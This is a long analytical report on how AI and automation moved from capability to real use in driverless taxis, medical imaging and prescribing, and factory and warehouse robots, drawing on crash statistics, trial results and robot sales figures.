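Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was once Waymo's closest American rival. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. That October another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco, so a forecast that the city would have driverless taxis would have been right unless it specified Cruise as the operator.

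Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started removing these monitors in January 2026. By October its zone in Houston covered roughly 250 square miles. Waymo was adding about that much in a single week across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Amazon's Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 but offered free rides because it needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards before it could charge.

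Chinese operators are much closer to Waymo's scale. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about six months after Waymo reached that number. Pony.ai and WeRide each had around a thousand robotaxis by early 2026. Several of these companies also operate in the Gulf states, where governments have invited them.

Driverless trucks began later, even though freeway driving looks easier than city driving. Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the truck, though Aurora maintained that its system didn't need the observer. The system's ability hadn't changed in those weeks, but PACCAR had something to lose and had decided to be more careful.

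Private cars have made the least progress. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022, initially for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2. A taxi company can keep its cars inside a mapped area, call them in before a storm and inspect them every day. A private owner expects to drive anywhere, so the car needs a much larger operational design domain before it is worth a high price.

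### Evidence on safety

Whether Waymo's cars have reached the standard for a city depends on how often they crash, and there is now good evidence of their crash rate. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The data on Waymo's crashes come from federally required reports and include crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. They exclude freeways and are adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and the human injury rate is raised to account for crashes not reported to the police.

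On this comparison, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. In many of these, a human driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo.

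An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four cities and years. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile. The results by city in Carrier Management (2026) range from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, with 35% fewer in San Francisco. The whole study included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, so the Austin figure is unreliable.

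Studies with other designs have found similar results. One used insurance claims, which avoid some of the gaps in police records, over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that study's results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all American driverless operators. This method doesn't need mileage data, which only Waymo provides, but it can't show whether the other companies' cars crash less often than human drivers.

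Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over the same distance. The evidence also comes only from roads where Waymo chose to drive, so it is little help in judging how safe the cars are in snow or on freeways.

The capability date can also differ between two cities just because people drive better in one of them. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was similar in every city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If every city required driverless cars to have 80% fewer injury crashes than its own drivers, the same cars would qualify in San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta but not in Los Angeles or Phoenix.

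### Setbacks and remote help

Crash statistics also miss some of the problems that worry cities most. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. After further cases in Austin, the National Transportation Safety Board began an investigation in January 2026. The road safety regulator opened another inquiry that month, after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

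On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of intersections with dark lights that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed, and cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

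Remote assistance normally works well because cars need it at different times. A worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, but the car still does the driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter, about one every 200 miles. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise's staff had to assist its cars every two and a half to five miles, though the two companies may have counted differently.

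Waymo still relies on remote workers, so anyone forecasting a service that works with no people at all should treat it as a separate setting with a later date. Critics sometimes say this help makes the cars less than driverless, but one worker for every 40 cars or so is a very different business from one driver in each car. The cars also have to avoid collisions without help, because nobody could respond to a remote request in the second before a crash. The safety results therefore seem to be a real achievement of the software. Relying on remote help does limit how well the service copes when something goes wrong for the whole fleet at once.

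Waymo also stopped using freeways in May 2026 and began to return only at the end of July. Its weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, before reaching September's record. A forecast that freeways would open by 2025 would have been right that November but looked wrong six months later. Resolution criteria for a date of use should therefore state how long the use must last.

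### Where the years went

Low reliability explains most of the wait up to 2020. No law stopped companies from offering driverless rides in Arizona, whose governor had welcomed the cars since 2015, and the companies had plenty of money. But they couldn't yet build a car that handled rare events well enough to drive without a safety driver. This part of the delay counts toward the capability date, as does much of the later wait for service on freeways and in snow.

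Regulation and liability have mattered more since then, at airports, in New York and for Aurora's trucks. They also ended Cruise's service, though only after its car had failed. In San Francisco, the effects of permission and ability are hard to separate, because the state granted permits in stages as the companies gathered evidence.

Cost and supply now seem to be the main limits on growth in cities where the service is already open. Adding rides requires depots, cars with expensive sensors, and people to clean and charge the cars. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo has still been able to borrow and raise money, but a company with less patient investors would have had to expand more slowly.

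Reorganising work has caused little delay for self-driving taxis, which may make them unusual. Waymo built a new company around its cars, so it didn't have to persuade an existing one to change. Passengers already knew how to call a car with an app, and in some cities they could use Uber's.

The public service in Phoenix opened 25 years after the drive across America, so the common claim that self-driving cars arrived decades late is fair if you count from the first impressive demonstrations. Compared with what the industry promised in the 2010s, the first service was only about three years late. Mass use is already at least five years later than forecast, and there is no sign of when it will arrive.

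Growth was only sometimes fast once a city opened. Phoenix's suburbs opened in October 2020, yet two and a half years later Waymo was giving just 10,000 rides a week in all its cities combined. Weekly rides then grew fiftyfold in less than three years, and have grown much more slowly since March 2026. A forecast based on only one of these periods would have been badly wrong.

But new cities have opened faster and faster. For years, Waymo's only public driverless service was in Phoenix. Four more cities had opened fully by the end of 2025, and ten followed in the first ten months of 2026. The same driving system serves them all, so what it learns in one city helps in the next. For an American city with mild weather and willing regulators, a forecaster could now do fairly well by adding a local delay to a shared capability date. That wouldn't have worked for freeways, because the system wasn't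 ready to carry the public on them until five years after it began doing so on city streets.

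## AI in medicine: scans, screening and prescriptions

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice. The advice also assumed that hospitals would soon let AI interpret scans and that radiologists would then have too little work left.

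### Radiologists since 2016

The number of radiologists in the United States has grown slowly. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, had 30,723 on its records in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17%, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports a separate count by Yale researchers, which rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2022. Over that period, the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

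Radiologists' work has grown much faster. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. AI has done little to reduce their workload so far, partly because doctors have to check its output, as Issue Number One (2026) found. Young doctors still want the job, and in 2026 they filled 97.6% of the 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology.

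Hinton's advice was bad, because a doctor who followed it in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay and unfilled jobs. But these figures don't rule out that AI saves labour, because the shortage might have been worse without it.

By May 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, as Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. It was also using more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology and cardiology. One measures kidney volume, which a radiologist used to do largely by hand, and saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. Mayo is famous and attracts patients from far away, so its hiring is a poor guide to the profession as a whole. Still, a department can clearly automate many tasks while hiring more people.

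Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026 he gave two more reasons for his mistake in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). One was that doctors order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper, so making radiologists faster doesn't necessarily reduce their number. The other was that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to anyone. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gives no date and doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

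He may have been close to right about image analysis alone. Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing that AI would match or exceed radiologists at reading scans. How much that matters depends on the type of scan, the hospital, and what the radiologist does while the AI is reading.

### AI as a second reader

In the oldest arrangement, software marks suspicious areas while a radiologist reads the scan. American clinics used such software widely well before Hinton's forecast. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved it for mammograms in 1998, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Medicare started paying for it in 2001, and radiologists earned an extra $7 for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

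Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Forecasters who use "capability date + adoption delay" assume that buyers wait until a system is good enough, but here the payment brought the software into wide use before it was good enough, so the adoption delay was in effect negative.

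Part of the trouble was that the software changed how doctors read mammograms. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read them with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group apparently took a lack of prompts to mean that the film showed no cancer. So a test of software by itself may be a poor guide to how a doctor will perform with it.

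Newer systems are much better. Imperial College London, whose researchers took part in the work, reports that Google's AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women in old scans from England's breast screening programme, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* reports that the AI also caught a quarter of the cancers that two human readers had missed and that were found before the next screening.

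A Stockholm hospital has tried AI in place of one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. Among 55,581 women screened in 2021 and 2022, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246. Healthcare in Europe gives the number of women recalled for further tests as 1,629 for two radiologists, 1,556 for one radiologist with AI, and 861 for AI alone. Even the results for AI alone involved people, because radiologists discussed every scan that the AI flagged before they decided whom to recall.

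### AI that decides who reads a mammogram

Another Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested using software to determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it enrolled 105,934 women at four sites and randomly assigned them either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it so that each score would go to about a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to finish their own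 reading before turning on the marks, which may have protected them from the over-reliance seen in 2004.

If 90% of mammograms need one reading and 10% need two, the average falls from 2 readings per woman to 1.1, a 45% reduction. The actual reduction was 44%.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
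| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be aggressive, and they are the best sign of what a programme has missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because that interval includes an increase, the trial didn't establish a reduction, although news coverage such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported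 one. The trial did establish that the rate with AI wasn't more than 20% higher, the margin the researchers had set in advance, which is enough for a programme that wants to save radiologists' time.

The benefit of finding the extra cancers is less clear. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra ones probably wouldn't have been found within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some of the women never needed. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which is encouraging because these are among the least dangerous. Later screening rounds should give a clearer answer.

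Health services have responded to this technology at very different speeds. The Swedish region of Värmland has used AI since 2022 to pick out low-risk mammograms for a single reading, according to Sectra, which supplies its imaging software. The trial had no results at that point. Many other Swedish regions have since started, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, describes the work as little more than connecting software to existing IT systems, in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. England chose to run its own trial, which began in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the idea in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).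 If England waits for its trial to finish, routine use there will begin at least seven years after Värmland's.

The capability date may explain some of that gap. MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were experienced. England invites women every three years, while Sweden invites them every 18 months to two years, so a cancer that English screeners miss has longer to grow. But most of the gap seems to come from how much evidence each health service wants before it changes how it screens. In the United States the same software would save far less work, because normally only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

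### Diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many miss them. In April 2018, less than two years after Hinton spoke, the FDA authorised a system called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to diagnose this damage from photographs of the retina without a doctor looking at them. In the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system correctly identified 87% of people with more than mild retinal disease and 91% of those without it.

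The permission is narrow. According to Mousa, the main conditions are that the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease, and the photographs must be sharp and centred on the correct part of the eye. If the photographs aren't good enough, the software has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist. These conditions work much like the operational design domain of a self-driving taxi.

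Payment took longer. A billing code for this kind of screening took effect in January 2021, and Medicare set a national price in 2022. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford searched about 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for uses of AI, and found 15,097 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. About 38 million Americans have diabetes. The data didn't cover every patient, and some clinics may use the software without billing for it, but use was still tiny compared with the need. A clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, and see enough patients with diabetes to recover the cost.

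The software can help patients even though it is not widely used. In a Baltimore trial, all the young people with diabetes who were offered AI eye screening during their ordinary appointments completed it. In the comparison group, who had to visit an eye doctor separately, 22% did so within six months. The main benefit was that patients didn't have to make another appointment, which would not have shown up in a test of the software's accuracy against a specialist's.

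### Risk scores in hospitals

Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic records, also offered them a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic didn't seek FDA authorisation for the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. On a common scale of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

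Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The original is much weaker than current AI, so it doesn't show what hospitals could use now. But like mammogram software, it was widely used before anyone had shown that it met a sensible standard. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the failures of such tools as a reason to expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. The failures are good evidence that AI is difficult to use in hospitals, but weak evidence that hospitals adopt it slowly, since they adopted this model too fast.

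### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows the safety and privacy rules in its contract. Doctors check the system's decisions for the first 250 patients. The system can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for at most 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

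Legal permission came quickly, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing the AI's work. In results from the first five months, published in May, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI would therefore have renewed a prescription when the doctor disagreed in about 6.5% of all cases (72% × 9%). Some of these disagreements may have been minor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But if it is roughly right, a service that handled 100,000 requests without supervision would make about 6,500 renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

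The pilot's rules may still change. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah complained of being blindsided by the pilot. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also examined whether Doctronic should need access to each patient's existing health record. Anyone forecasting when AI will prescribe drugs has to decide whether legal permission is enough or the AI must work with no doctor checking the result. Utah had met the first standard in January but hadn't met the second in May.

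### From a good test result to routine use

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Few of these devices bring in much money from insurers. Wu and colleagues found claims for only 16 kinds of AI procedure by mid-2023, and only two, for heart disease and diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. Hospitals can use AI without charging separately for it, so claims understate its use. But Mousa cites a broader measure, a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice.

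A device on the list has passed the first step, approval, which is fairly easy for software that assists a doctor. Its maker usually has to show only that it performs as well as a product already on the market. About 96% of listed devices took this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The evidence behind them can be thin, and IntuitionLabs describes an audit of 691 devices that found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes and effects on patients. Software that works without a doctor must meet a much stricter standard, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Its maker must also prove that it will stop when a scan is blurred or comes from an unusual machine.

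Approval requirements can also keep hospitals from using the newest models. Mousa writes that a company needs new approval each time it retrains a model, though FDA guidance from August 2025 lets companies get planned changes approved in advance.

The software then has to work in the hospital that buys it. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from another hospital, where scanners or patients may differ. Among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. A careful hospital therefore tests software on its own patients first, which takes time. If the software fails, the delay is due to low reliability, and the hospital's capability date is later than its neighbour's.

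Most approved imaging models also detect just one condition, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. General models may change this. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that Alibaba published one for medical images in *Science* in September 2026. If they work well, capability dates for different scans will move closer together.

Payment and liability are separate obstacles that better software doesn't directly remove. Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose that money, however accurate the AI was. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and one of them, Berkley, has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". The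 maker of IDx-DR got round this by promising to pay for damage caused by the software's errors if the clinic follows the FDA's conditions. Other companies could do the same, but only if they trust their software enough to bear the risk.

Cost and supply matter less for scans than for taxis, since most of the software runs on computers that hospitals already have. They matter more for eye screening, because it requires cameras. It is still unclear whether AI-supported mammography is worth its price, and the MASAI researchers are working on an economic analysis.

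Reorganising work is the last obstacle, and Hinton overlooked it. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI took over all the interpretation, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans. If the other work grew in line with the number of scans, a 56% increase in scans (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56) would return the number of radiologists to its original level. Scans increased by a similar amount when hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made reading faster. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa found no sign that radiologists lost their jobs.

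The 36% figure doesn't apply to every radiologist. Some work remotely and do little except read scans, and one former emergency radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. AI could replace much more of a job like that, so even "radiologist" may be too broad a category for a single forecast.

Of the four sources of delay, low reliability mattered most for the old mammogram software and for Epic's model, although buyers didn't wait for it to improve. For AI that reads scans on its own, payment rules and liability now look like a larger obstacle than reliability in the United States, at least for common conditions and good images. In European breast screening, the delay comes mostly from the time health services take to gather their own evidence.

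### Tools that doctors adopted quickly

Doctors have nonetheless adopted some AI tools quickly. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, don't normally need FDA authorisation. The Permanente Medical Group in California gave its doctors one in October 2023, and within ten weeks 3,442 of them had used it in about 300,000 consultations. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using AI for at least one work task rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024.

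Chatbots have spread among doctors even without hospitals' help. In February 2024, 15 months after the launch of ChatGPT, 20% of about 1,000 British family doctors surveyed said they had used such tools in clinical practice. OpenEvidence, a company whose chatbot answers medical questions with references to journals, said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors logged in every day. These tools took at most two or three years to go from usable product to wide use.

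Fast adoption doesn't mean the benefits are large. A randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two ambient scribes. One cut the time doctors spent writing notes by about 10%, and the other made no clear difference.

Regulation only partly explains why AI scribes have spread faster than AI scan readers. A doctor can start using a scribe without changing how anyone else works. She can correct the draft before she signs it, so a mistake takes a minute to fix, and she remains responsible for the notes as she was before. The hospital also keeps its fee. An AI that reads scans or renews prescriptions on its own has none of these advantages, and would still lack most of them without FDA regulation.

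Companies are trying to build on the success of AI scribes. Abridge, a scribe maker, has expanded into billing, insurance authorisation and support for doctors' decisions, according to AI in Healthcare's *Brain-Tumour AI Out-Diagnoses Neuropathologists* (2026). If doctors adopt the decision support as quickly as they adopted the note-taking, whether a doctor signs off on the output probably affects the speed of adoption more than the difficulty of the task does.

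## Robots and AI in factories and warehouses

Unlike AI scribes, electric motors spread slowly, because American factory owners had to change almost everything to get the full benefit. People who expect AI to take decades often cite this history, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and only in the following decade did manufacturing productivity begin to grow unusually fast.

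A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, so owners stacked the work on several floors. Many of the first owners to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this change usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

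The comparison fits some kinds of AI better than others. Software that forecasts sales can run on computers a factory already owns, and the company can copy it to all its plants in a day. A robot is more like a motor, because someone has to build, ship and install it, then fit it into the flow of work. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a method for scoring companies' AI opportunities, cites David in support of lags of 20 to 30 years for major technologies. But for a single company's AI projects, it assumes 12 to 18 months of costs, with the value emerging over 24 to 42 months. Unlike motors, AI might also help engineers redesign a factory. Software still causes disruption if it changes who does what, though, so David's explanation may apply to AI even if his timescale doesn't.

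### Five million robots

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and about 5 million are now at work, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The five largest markets differ widely, both in how many robots they buy and in how many they have for each worker:

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2024 |
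|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

The figures per worker come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, which gives a world average of 132 robots per 10,000 workers. China bought 59% of the world's new robots in 2025, but it has so many factory workers that it ranks only 22nd by this measure. A year earlier the federation had ranked it third, with 470. The federation then switched to updated Chinese employment data, and the figure fell by about two thirds even though China had added robots. With that switch, a forecast that China would overtake Germany would have gone from right to wrong.

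Robot adoption varies as much between industries as between countries. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that electronics makers, carmakers and the metal and machinery industry bought more than 70% of China's new robots. Carmakers' purchases rose 38% in a year, while textile companies' purchases fell 92%. Food and drink companies' purchases fell 37% after rising 86% the year before, so one year's growth in one industry is weak evidence of a trend.

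Over a longer period, growth has been steady and fairly slow. The world installed 254,000 robots in 2015, and installations have since grown by about 9% a year, a rate that doubles them roughly every eight years. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers, expects 806,000 installations in 2029, or growth of about 7.5% a year. It writes that AI and easier programming are opening up new uses, but it doesn't expect them to speed up growth this decade.

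Most of these five million machines have little to do with AI. They repeat movements that an engineer programmed, or a person controls them remotely. If we used their number to measure AI in factories, we would wrongly conclude that AI arrived there decades ago.

### Three machines, three dates

General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961 and was using robots to weld car bodies by the end of the decade. A welding robot in a fixed cell needs very little intelligence, because the line brings the same joint to the same place every time and a fence keeps people away. Robots have been capable of this work for more than fifty years. The main limit on their use now is production volume, since the cost of programming and fixtures makes sense only over thousands of identical parts.

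A mobile robot in a warehouse has to find its way around and avoid collisions, but it can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, whereas a robot hand that misses a glass by that much has failed. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots slid under shelves and carried them to workers, on a floor closed to people. A robot that shares the floor with people has to meet a higher standard, and Amazon introduced one, Proteus, in 2022.

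A humanoid on a mixed assembly line would have a much harder job. Different car models arrive one after another, and each needs its own clips, trim and flexible cables. The robot would have to handle parts it hadn't seen before, at the speed of the line, with people beside it. No company has shown a robot doing this.

A car company could therefore have started using welding robots in the 1960s and mobile robots in the 2010s, and still be waiting for the third machine. No one can usefully answer "When will robots work in car factories?" without knowing which machine is meant.

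### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, took this approach for robots that act without human control. Writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they looked for the best robot of any shape and judged its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning its ability to cope with new objects and places. They then put each task on a five-step scale:

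| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
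| Production deployment | picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks have reached real use, but only one of the other eleven has. Robots do well in surroundings that leave room for error or that engineers can design around the robot, as in a warehouse. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place, and Rivière and Denain regard the lack of transfer to other tasks and places as the main obstacle.

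The ratings are two people's judgements, based partly on videos that companies chose to release. They describe the best robot in the world at each task, so the date of a high rating is closer to when a robot could first do the task than to when an ordinary warehouse could buy one. The ratings date from February 2026, so the best robots may have improved since.

A rating can also change with small details of the setting. Connecting cables inside a PC gets a low rating because the case is cramped and the robot can't see well. But CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and reports that they succeed 99% of the time at human speed. If that is accurate, robots can already insert cables where the connections are easy to reach, but may be years away from doing it inside a PC.

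### Amazon and other warehouses

According to Rivière and Denain, Amazon has more than a million robots, but most can do little on their own. One of the more capable is Vulcan, a fixed arm that works in an area without people. It takes items from storage and puts items away, including soft ones such as a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle something. Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses.

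Other warehouses use Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people can. It costs between $300,000 and $500,000, and an employee has to move it into place before it starts.

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. At 99%, someone has to deal with ten failures in every thousand items, compared with one at 99.9%, so at the higher rate one person can look after about ten times as many robots.

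Mobile robot sales are still much smaller than factory arm sales, but they are growing faster. Companies bought 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, 21% more than the year before, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). At that rate, sales would double in under four years. In the United States, most customers now pay for these robots as a service instead of buying them.

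### Humanoids on trial

Companies sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, or one for every 86 industrial robots. In Reuters' report on the figures, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics said that many weren't doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to collect AI training data. Carmakers were running pilots with at most a few dozen robots per plant.

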